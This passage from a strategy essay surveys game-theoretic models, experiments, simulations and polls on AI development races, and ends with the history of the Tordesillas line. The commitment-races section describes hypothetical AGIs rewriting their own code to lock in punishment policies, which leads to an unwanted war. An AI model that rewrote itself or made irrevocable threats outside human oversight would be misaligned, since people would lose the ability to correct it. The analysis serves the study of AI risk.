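Safety research can increase the total danger in the same model. Suppose a 30 per cent risk of disaster deters both states from using the most powerful version of a weapon. If researchers then halve the risk and both states deploy that version, the total danger rises. Stafford and colleagues find that this response can cancel or reverse the benefit of a safety improvement when rivals are not yet using the riskiest versions. If rivals are already using them, making them safer does not have this drawback.

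### Commitments made before thinking

An actor can also gain by binding itself to a future action before it has built or deployed anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described the danger of this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Suppose two parties must divide 100 and get nothing unless they agree. If one irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 80, and the other learns of this in time, the other does better to take 20 than nothing. Each therefore wants to commit first. If each commits to 80 before hearing from the other, both get nothing, although thought and discussion might have led them to 50 each.

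Kokotajlo considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give way, and will give way to a credible threat however unfair it is. An agent can come first in this race if its rival learns of its commitment, or correctly predicts it, before making one, even if the agent does not act earlier in time. Time spent thinking is then a disadvantage, because the agent may discover a rival's commitment and have to yield to it.

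In his example, two AGIs think briefly about bargaining and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They adopt different theories of fair division, so a demand that seems reasonable to one is bullying to the other. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war that neither wanted. An AI with good values could also end up in such a war if it fixed its bargaining policy too early.

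One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents are under pressure to commit before they are wise enough to know which commitments are better. Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. He answers that an AGI could bind itself by changing its own code, which would make its threats far more credible than a person's, and that it might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big.

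The race depends on two conditions: agents yield to commitments once they learn of them, and they cannot take back their own. If B would refuse an unfair demand even when refusing leaves it worse off, A gains nothing by making the demand first. But B's policy of refusal may itself be an early commitment, and B would then have had to judge correctly, before the bargaining began, which demands are unfair.

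## Models in which mutual restraint holds

In most of the models above, an actor that waits cannot make its rival wait too. It gains some influence if the two will face the same choice repeatedly, because each can then hold back only for as long as the other does. This works only if each side would notice cheating soon enough for its response to hurt the cheater.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

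Suppose A and B choose in every period whether to race. Each gets R if both hold back and P if both race. If only one races, it gets T, the largest of the three payoffs, and the other gets the lowest payoff of all. Both promise to hold back until they discover a breach and then to race permanently. Let δ be the weight each puts on the next period relative to the present one. Let k be the number of periods for which cheating goes unanswered, which is the detection lag plus any time needed to respond.

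A cheater gets T for k periods and P in every later one, while an honest party gets R throughout. Adding up the discounted payoffs, holding back is at least as good as cheating when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 for a lag of six periods and 0.48 for seven, so restraint holds at six but not at seven. Holding back is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six periods and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven.

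There are remedies besides better inspection. If the cheater's payoff fell from 5 to 4, restraint would survive a lag of ten periods. If δ rose to 0.95 instead, it would survive a lag of thirteen. With periods of a year, even the original six would seem ample time to detect cheating, though the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for longer.

The weight δ also reflects the chance that there will be another period. A government that expects superintelligence to settle everything within two years has little reason to protect an agreement for the sake of the third year. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that people in experiments cooperate more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas than in single ones, and more still when another round is more likely. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that slow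 reactions reduce cooperation, although one proof shows that players can still cooperate despite delays if they wait long enough before responding.

The condition fails if a single breach can give one side lasting control before the other can respond. Suppose B needs four periods of secret work to gain such control over A, and A needs six to notice. B then gets 5 in every period, worth 50 at δ = 0.9, against 30 for restraint. More patience does not help, because 5 in every period is worth more than 3 in every period at any δ.

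Even if A could not notice sooner, B might hold back because it feared its own project. If the project had a chance x of destroying both sides at the outset, cheating would be worth 50(1 − x), and B would prefer restraint when x was above 0.4.

### Two firms and a shared hazard

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study how far such a fear can restrain two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently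 ends their profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause if existing systems are above the threshold.

A firm with capability a, facing a rival with capability b, earns e^(αa − βb) at each moment. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers its profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

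The simplest case starts with the firms tied at the safety threshold and a hazard λ that is the same at every distance above it. For each unit of present profit, a firm's total payoff is:

both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

both race: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Racing raises profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) and the hazard by λ, so joint pacing is better when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 and pacing is worth 0.40. Racing is worth 0.36 when λ is 0.8 and 0.43 when λ is 0.3, so the firms race in the second case.

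A second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard. Its rival does not slow down in return, so the danger must be greater to make this worthwhile. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
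| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.345 it would have earned by racing from the start. Which equilibrium the firms reach therefore depends on what each expects the other to do. A public announcement that each expects the other to pace could make a large difference here, but would make none at a hazard below 0.5.

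The pacing strategy also covers cases where one firm is ahead. The firm behind always races. The leader races up to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up. Once the firms are level and the threshold has reached them, they advance together at speed g. The leader chooses where to stop by weighing the extra profit from its lead against the extra danger. If the hazard is constant, it stops at once or never, because stopping immediately brings the greatest benefit. If the hazard starts near zero and rises with distance, the leader may benefit from racing briefly first. If the threshold is already far behind, the leader never stops, since it would lose years of growth during a pause and remain exposed to danger throughout.

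The leader thus lets its rival catch up completely, which few real front-runners would do willingly. It accepts this in the model because being ahead brings higher profits but never control over the other firm. A breach can end the game only by causing a disaster that also ruins the cheater. The results are therefore better evidence about companies competing for customers than about states that expect the winner to dominate the loser.

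Within those limits, a higher hazard favours pacing in this model because the rival may respond. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe did not make a state more cautious, because its rival would deploy anyway. Patience and faster safety research also favour pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and a hazard of 0.8 moves from the middle region to the one where only pacing survives. Spending on safety research could therefore make a race less attractive as well as less dangerous. But when the hazard rises in proportion to how far development is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as development can.

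Firms that cooperate do not always choose safety. For some values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms earn more by taking turns developing dangerously than by pacing. The firms count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may see progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Profits and danger begin at deployment, which is also when the other firm finds out. A cheater can therefore race unseen for time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival can then race too, but cannot close the gap.

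Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives up to some maximum lag. In the example above, that maximum is 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, about 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.87 at 0.95, so firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. If the unit were a year, 0.35 would be about four months. That is not a forecast, because a discount rate of 3 would then make next year's profits worth only 5 per cent of today's.

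Above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag. But joint racing from a tie is also an equilibrium at every lag and hazard level. If B races, A cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because B's capability alone is enough to cause it. So even a very high hazard doesn't guarantee that the firms will restrain each other.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their unreleased models. This would shorten the lag without requiring the firms to slow their releases or trust each other's reports.

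### Four worlds for two states

States may care more about dominating each other than about profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two such states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Each state either races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries no risk. A state that pauses can still win, so a pause in this model is closer to very careful development than to a permanent halt.

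A safe victory is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence. Each state's chance of winning depends on its lead, on how predictable the technology is and on whether it races. These values lead to one of four "worlds":

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
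| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both race |

According to the paper's formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with a fairly predictable technology both race if C is below about 1.6, meaning that catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, they are in the Trust world. If losing is less bad (W = 0.7), the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

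If one state has a lead large enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6 both pause, whereas equally matched states would need a C of 8.9 to be sure of doing so. A clear lead can thus make a moratorium easier, as long as the laggard also fears catastrophe enough to pause.

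The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys, not a figure calculated from them. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often about 5 per cent, but that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers gave very bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. At a risk of 5 per cent, the two boundaries for equal states become 2.9 and 5.2, so the Trust world shrinks from both ends. This happens partly because the model assumes that a state taking less risk also gains less speed. In practice, the time a developer saves by skipping a test may not depend on how much the test matters.

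### A dilemma of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. But if those assumptions hold, a race is also more dangerous, because a threatened rival might attack, developers might lose control of a system that improved very fast, and the few people in charge of the system might seize power at home.

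Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that both hold back over winning a race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table, read in the usual way, swaps these last two payoffs, but their argument works only with the order given here.) Each state therefore does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races, so the game is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

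If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected payoff of 10p and racing has one of 1 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one ninth. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect. The threshold is low because the payoff for being subjugated is only slightly below the payoff for a joint race. If it were −10, p would have to exceed 0.58. They accept that a rational state may race if it distrusts its rival. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, so it goes ahead.

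### A rival who sees no danger

Roussel and colleagues assume that a catastrophe would be equally bad for both states, and leave the case where the states' beliefs differ to future work. Katzke and Futerman assume that both states are well informed. Suppose instead that A fears superintelligence and B does not.

In the first model, suppose A and B are equally capable and B has a C of 1, so B races whatever A does. If A's C is 5, A would have joined a mutual pause, but it now races too, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If A's C is 10, A pauses alone, B wins 82 per cent of the time, and the risk falls only to 12 per cent.

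The trust dilemma disappears in the same way. Suppose B values winning alone at 12 because it expects to control its system and avoid a war. B then races even if A holds back, and A races too, because racing gives it 1 and holding back gives it 0. Even perfect verification would not help, since it would only show A that B was racing.

Suspicion alone can cause a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which a rival may be irrational and never stop. A firm that saw no danger would behave the same way. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. If trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, the probability that two rational firms race forever shrinks with the square of the odds that a rival is irrational.

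Threatening to race may not deter such a rival either. The detection-lag condition assumes that B prefers joint restraint to a joint race, but a rival who sees no danger may welcome faster progress by everyone. A would have to threaten B with something it dislikes, such as sanctions or a loss of access to chips, or persuade B that the danger is real. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and new government safety institutes. This evidence suggests that concern is growing, but not that any government considers catastrophe several times as bad as victory would be good.

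### Pausing from behind

A laggard that is certain to lose may have a reason to stop even if it thinks the danger is small. The forum post *pause from behind losing heroically* sets out four conditions for this: the laggard cannot catch up at current speeds, the leader will not slow down enough to let it, whoever reaches superintelligence first will control everything, and the laggard would rather live under the leader than have an AI system take over. Under these conditions, the laggard loses nothing by stopping, and it gains if there is any chance that the leader will use the extra time for safety. For example, if a pause by the leader would cut the risk of AI takeover by 8 percentage points, and the laggard thinks there is a one in four chance of that pause, stopping cuts the risk by 2 points on average.

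If the laggard pauses, the leader can safely pause too, provided it would know when the laggard resumed and neither a head start from resuming first nor a new technical approach could let the laggard overtake it. The leader doesn't have to trust the laggard to stay paused, because it can resume when the laggard does.

The follower does the opposite in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where catching up always brings more profit and makes the leader more willing to slow down. AI companies that are behind earn money from their models, so second place has value for them. A hostile laggard might also prefer a gamble to certain defeat, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. The post's author has since abandoned most of the argument, writing in a May 2026 edit to *pause from behind losing heroically* that AI progress may not be smooth enough for this plan and that a short pause seems far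 too little to solve alignment.

### Deals that have to come early

Pausing from behind requires both sides to know who would win, but some agreements are possible only while neither side knows. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse compares these agreements to home insurance, which has to be bought before lightning strikes the house. His main example is a promise by the United States and China to share future resources, the kind of bargain he and MacAskill proposed earlier.

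Suppose that without a deal one of them will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Suppose also that each values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 100 units to 1,000 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, the gamble is then worth no more to either than a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to make it give up the gamble:

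| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split if the American chance was between about 8 and 92 per cent. At 99 per cent, the United States would demand at least 91 per cent of the resources.

Waiting for better information reduces the surplus on average, even when one side is already ahead. When the American chance is 80 per cent, the surplus is about 8,400. If news is equally likely to lower that chance to 65 per cent or raise it to 95, the surplus will become about 9,600 or 3,700 respectively, an average of roughly 6,600. The side that is ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other can offer it a larger share to sign now.

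The deal depends on the powers being averse to risk. A government that valued 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000 would gain nothing by trading an even chance of 10,000 for a certain 5,000. Both sides must also roughly agree on the odds, because a government convinced that it will win sees little reason to insure against losing.

Such a deal would make restraint easier if both powers believed in it, because it would reduce the winner's advantage, W. But a power sure of winning would gain most by breaking its promise, and sanctions or a bad reputation would hardly matter to a state about to dominate the others. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the argument, objects that stronger parties have often broken earlier deals. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow in proportion and respond to small breaches as they occur. Each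 would have to be able to observe the other, care enough about future cooperation and be unable to win by a single breach, as in the simple repeated game. He also considers a jointly built enforcement body, and AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the state that built them. He is unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not.

An early deal is itself a foundational decision, and people would make it before they had time to reflect. Moorhouse cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

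He proposes several guardrails. Only people who could show that they understood a deal would be allowed to make it. A court or an agreed future AI model could void a deal if someone had seriously misjudged it, given what was knowable at the time. Nobody could stake more than a fixed part of their future resources, perhaps 10 per cent. Rules could also forbid people from using what they gained in harmful ways, such as building weapons.

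These safeguards suit private individuals better than governments, since no court could test a great power's understanding or void its treaties against its will. Moorhouse suggests that governments make smaller deals that cover only some resources or expire after a set time. An expiry date limits the harm from a bad bargain, but it gives each side a reason to race for a stronger position before the next negotiation.

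## Experiments, exercises and surveys

The models describe players who calculate their best move, but real people may panic, trust a stranger or copy what worked last time. Researchers have therefore put volunteers into small versions of the same situations, run role-play games about an AI race, and surveyed the public about what it wants.

### Moving first for a prize

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) tested how rivals affect the option value of waiting. In their experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, watched a line on a screen that showed the value of an investment. The value started at 50, moved up or down by 3 per cent five times a second and tended to rise, but at every step the opportunity had a small chance of vanishing. A student could buy at any moment by paying a private cost between 50 and 80, and kept the difference between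 the value and that cost. The students played ten rounds alone and then 25 in groups of three, where only the first buyer earned anything.

Students who played alone bought at a median value of about 80 in one version of the game and 87 in another, where waiting was worth more. With two rivals, the median was 66 or 67 in both versions, so students did not respond to how much waiting was worth. For a student with a cost of 60, that is a profit of about 7 instead of 20 or 27. Students with rivals also became less patient with practice. At first they held out for a profit of 7 or 8 points, and they settled for slightly less with each round.

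The student with the lowest cost bought first about 80 per cent of the time, and the student with the highest cost did so less than 5 per cent of the time. This is efficient when the buyer bears the whole cost. But if some AI developers lower their costs by skipping safety tests, the same pattern favours those developers.

The students had no way to agree to wait, and they learned what their rivals had done only after the round. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when waiting cannot slow their rivals. It does not show whether AI developers are in that position.

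### Moving first out of fear

People may also strike first when there is nothing to win. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game in which two players each start with 1,500 yen and can press a button within 60 seconds. If neither presses, both keep all their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. Neither player can see what the other is doing.

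*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a follow-up experiment in which almost half the participants pressed a button to attack the other player. When only one of the two players had a working button, that player had nothing to fear, and only one person in 26 pressed it. Most of the attacks were therefore due to fear, and very few to spite.

The follow-up used lower stakes. Its 176 students at Hokkaido University started with 1,000 yen, about $9, and a strike destroyed 500. Nineteen per cent attacked. The students were grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but they attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other. Every player had a working button, so this experiment alone could not show whether players attacked out of fear or spite.

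Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the experiments, calls staying passive clearly the better choice. That depends on what the other player does. Suppose both are equally fast and the other tries to attack with probability p. Average losses in the original game are then:

holding back: 1,000p

attacking: 100(1 − p) + 550p

Attacking is better when the probability that the other player attacks is above 0.18. If half of all players attack, holding back loses 500 yen on average and attacking loses 325, so players were right to fear each other. In the follow-up, the threshold rises to one third. Only 19 per cent of players attacked, so attacking out of fear was a mistake. It lost about 139 yen on average, compared with about 97 for holding back.

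The attack rate may have differed for other reasons, since these were separate experiments. But the calculation gives a reason to limit the harm a first mover can do. If A could tolerate coming second, it would need a much stronger suspicion of B before pre-emption made sense. Unlike the students, governments can talk, watch each other and retaliate later.

### How fast the other side can answer

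In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let players respond to each other. Students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 60 seconds at a time, changing partners each time. While both cooperated, each earned points at a rate of 10. If only one cheated, that player earned 14 or 18 and the partner earned nothing. If both cheated, each earned 4 or 8.

In one version of the one-minute game, 38 students could switch between cooperating and cheating at any moment and saw their partner's choice at once. In another, the minute was divided into eight equal steps, and players learned their partner's choice only at the end of each step. In a third, players made a single choice for the whole minute. The table gives the median share of time in which both players cooperated, after some practice.

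| Cheating alone / both cheating | Instant response | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

When people could respond instantly, they cooperated even if they stood to gain a lot by cheating and lose little from a breakdown in cooperation. With eight steps, they cooperated only if they stood to lose a lot from a breakdown. Quick reactions made up for weak incentives to cooperate, which is consistent with the detection-lag condition.

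Further sessions varied the number of steps from 2 to 60, with payoffs of 18 and 4. Friedman and Oprea had predicted the median share of cooperation with a formula in which x is the payoff for cheating alone, y the payoff when both cheat, and τ the response lag as a fraction of the whole game:

cooperation = 1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y)

At these payoffs, predicted cooperation falls to zero when the lag is about 24 per cent of the game. The results were close to that. Cooperation never got started with two or four steps, and with 60 it nearly reached the level seen with instant response. If the same proportions held for A's three years of debate, a lag of nine months would prevent cooperation, while one of two or three weeks would barely reduce it. They may not hold, but the comparison suggests measuring a lag as a share of the race's length as well as in months.

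The cheating in this experiment was easy for the students to deal with. When someone cheated before the last ten seconds, the pair returned to cooperating 85 per cent of the time, and switching from cooperation to cheating seldom gained anyone more than a cent. In an AI race, however, there may be no later chance to forgive a breach.

Cooperation did not unravel from the end of the game, although in theory it should have. When both players know the final moment, each should try to cheat just before the other, which pushes cheating back to the start. Apparently nobody cared about gaining a fraction of a cent by cheating slightly earlier, and most breaks that did occur came in the last three seconds. If the last move in an AI race could bring lasting control, rivals would have far more reason to cheat early.

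Outside the laboratory, fast observation has helped competitors cooperate at other people's expense. Friedman and Oprea describe a computerised fare system of the early 1990s that let American airlines watch and match each other's prices. According to the US Department of Justice, the airlines used it to keep fares high, costing consumers up to $2 billion.

### When cooperation is possible but risky

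An agreement can satisfy the mathematical condition for restraint and still fail because neither side dares to restrain itself first. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, in most cases with a known probability δ of another round. Most played many such games with different partners.

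Set the payoff for joint cooperation at 1 and for joint cheating at 0. Let g be the extra gain from cheating a cooperator and ℓ the loss from being the one cheated. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when

δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

This is the detection-lag condition for a lag of one round, and it leaves out ℓ because it assumes that each player expects the other to cooperate. A player who thinks it equally likely that the other will always cheat, or will cooperate until somebody cheats, needs a higher δ:

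δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ)

The share of people who cooperated in the opening round depended on both conditions:

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| It can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| It also pays at even odds | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Even with experience, only about half of participants cooperated when an equilibrium allowed it, and the rate varied enormously between experiments. In one experiment with δ at 0.75, g at 1 and ℓ at 8, almost nobody cooperated by the seventh game, although cooperation was an equilibrium. In another, with δ at 0.875 and both g and ℓ at one third, 86 per cent did. By the formula that Dal Bó and Fréchette use, cooperating made sense in the first experiment only if a player was at least 80 per cent sure that the other would cooperate, compared with 5 per cent in the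 second.

This suggests that restraint is less likely between states that expect the loser to be dominated, because ℓ is then very large, as in the harsher version of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Such states may not sign a treaty that only punishes cheating. They would also need some protection against the damage done before the punishment takes effect.

People responded much more strongly to the chance of future rounds as they gained experience. For typical payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. Governments will not be able to practise a race to superintelligence, so their leaders may respond to the incentives less sharply than the models predict. They could trust a rival that has a strong incentive to cheat,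 or race against one that would have waited.

### Role-playing an AI race

Participants in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as they compete to develop "radically transformative AI". Unlike the students, they can negotiate, steal, impose export controls or go to war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. The lessons come from a structured interview with the three senior facilitators, and many describe how frequently something happened as "often" or "generally" without giving a count.

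Races usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Companies then tended to side with their own country. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or research secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts that a leader could stay far ahead, and suggests that the first-mover advantage is smaller than racers hope.

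The races remained dangerous even when one bloc had a small advantage. When one bloc was about to win, the losing bloc often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. The facilitators say running the games left them much more worried about war between the powers.

Players did make agreements, usually after governments had taken control of their companies or formed partnerships with them. Trust was still difficult and deception was common, yet good outcomes almost always required coordination. The facilitators came to think that the powers often had to guarantee each other's autonomy and values first, and they grew more accepting of China "winning" a race if such a guarantee protected Western states. In terms of the repeated games, the guarantee reduces ℓ, because a state that expects to keep governing itself has less to lose by trusting a rival that cheats.

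The race in this game is weak evidence that one would develop in reality, because the designers built the game around a race. They also built it partly to make players aware of catastrophic risk. How often theft succeeds and how soon a follower catches up depend on the rules and the facilitators' rulings. The exercise is more useful for finding moves that the simpler models omit. Few of those models include the loser bombing the winner's data centre, but players who controlled a military thought of using force without much prompting.

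### What the public wants

The best-known survey figure on superintelligence is from a Future of Life Institute poll. According to Roussel and colleagues, it found that 64 per cent of Americans believe nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but that poll dates from May 2023, more than two years earlier. It found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, a belief that is compatible with wanting the United States to build superintelligence first.

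In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause on developing more powerful systems. These figures suggest widespread unease, but they are a poor guide to how many people would accept a particular policy once they heard its drawbacks.

The poll question did not specify what China would do, which matters for the choice between racing and waiting. Suppose half of the 64 per cent would support a halt only if China also stopped. Support would then be 64 per cent for a joint halt and 32 per cent for an American halt alone, but the poll would still report 64 per cent. A pollster could measure the two separately by asking each person whether they would support a halt if China carried on, and then whether they would if China stopped and inspectors could confirm it. The answers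 would probably also depend on whether the question mentioned the danger of losing control or the danger of falling behind. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, argues that a halt by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and respondents who had just read that might well answer differently.

American polls cannot show how Chinese respondents would answer the same question with the United States as the rival. Even if strong majorities in both countries favored waiting, this would restrain a race only if officials acted on it, and officials would know more than the public about how close the other side was.

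## Claims made too early: Tordesillas, papal grants and effective occupation

In the investment experiment, the first student to buy kept the profit because the experimenters enforced the rule, but no higher authority enforces states' claims to land. In 1493 and 1494, Spain and Portugal divided between themselves almost all the land that Europeans had yet to find. The long history of that division tests the premise that the first to claim land keeps it.

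### A line through unseen lands

When Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, the rulers of Castile and Aragon, the kingdoms that became Spain, were one voyage ahead of Portugal in exploring westward. According to the Doctrine of Discovery Project, which publishes the papal texts, they feared that Portugal would join the race west, for which it was far better placed. Pope Alexander VI gave them a legal title in *Inter caetera*, a papal bull (formal decree). The version dated 4 May 1493, probably finished months later, describes a line from pole to pole, 100 leagues (500–600 kilometres) west of the Azores and Cape Verde islands. Spain was to have the lands beyond it, including those not yet found.

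The translation in the University of Groningen's *The Papal bull Inter Caetera Alexander VI May 4 1493* excludes from the grant to Spain any lands that a Christian ruler actually possessed by Christmas 1492. Anyone who defied the grant incurred excommunication. Spain thus had title to places that no European had seen, but it had only the threat of excommunication and its own ships to keep rivals out.

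Portugal had the stronger navy, as the World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* notes, and King John II objected to the pope's line. On 7 June 1494, thirteen months after the pope drew it, the two crowns agreed at Tordesillas to move the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands, at about 46°30′ W. According to the University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494*, this change gave Portugal a claim to Brazil six years before a Portuguese fleet landed there.

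Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* points out that the negotiators did not agree on how to locate the new line, and sailors could not yet measure longitude accurately. The Portuguese also overlooked the line's effect on the other side of the globe. The Habele Institute explains that if the line continued around the world, moving it west in the Atlantic could cost Portugal territory in Asia.

The omission mattered once Spanish ships reached the Moluccas, the spice islands of present-day Indonesia, in 1521 and both crowns claimed them. In the Treaty of Zaragoza of 1529, Spain sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats, and the two crowns drew a second line 297.5 leagues east of the islands. On a modern map, the Tordesillas line continues at about 133°30′ E and the Moluccas are near 127° E, so Portugal paid for islands that were already on its side.

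### Rivals who never signed

Francis I of France demanded to see the clause in "Adam's will" that excluded him from the division. MyHistorian's *Pope Alexander VI Issues Inter caetera Bull* names France, England and the Dutch Republic as states that never accepted the bull. Excommunication had little force against rulers who became Protestant, and the Spanish and Portuguese navies could not guard whole oceans. All three states founded colonies in parts of the Americas that Spain and Portugal had assigned to Spain.

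Spain eventually had to accept a division based on possession rather than a line when it made peace with the Dutch at Münster in 1648. Under the treaty, each side kept the places it held, and the Dutch could also keep any others they later conquered without breaking the treaty. Spain also agreed not to extend its navigation in the East Indies. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), the Swiss judge Max Huber concluded that these terms ruled out a title based on discovery alone, since the lands open to the Dutch must have included some that Spain claimed to have discovered but did not possess.

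Spain and Portugal also crossed their own lines. Portuguese settlers moved deep into the Amazon, and from 1565 Spain colonised the Philippines, which were on Portugal's side of the 1529 line. In the Treaty of Madrid of 13 January 1750, the two crowns gave up the old lines and agreed that each would mostly keep the land it occupied. Lawyers call this principle *uti possidetis*, "as you possess". Giannattasio notes in *Treaty of Madrid of 1750 and Court society* that historians usually credit the diplomat Alexandre de Gusmão with using the principle to win Portugal favourable terms.

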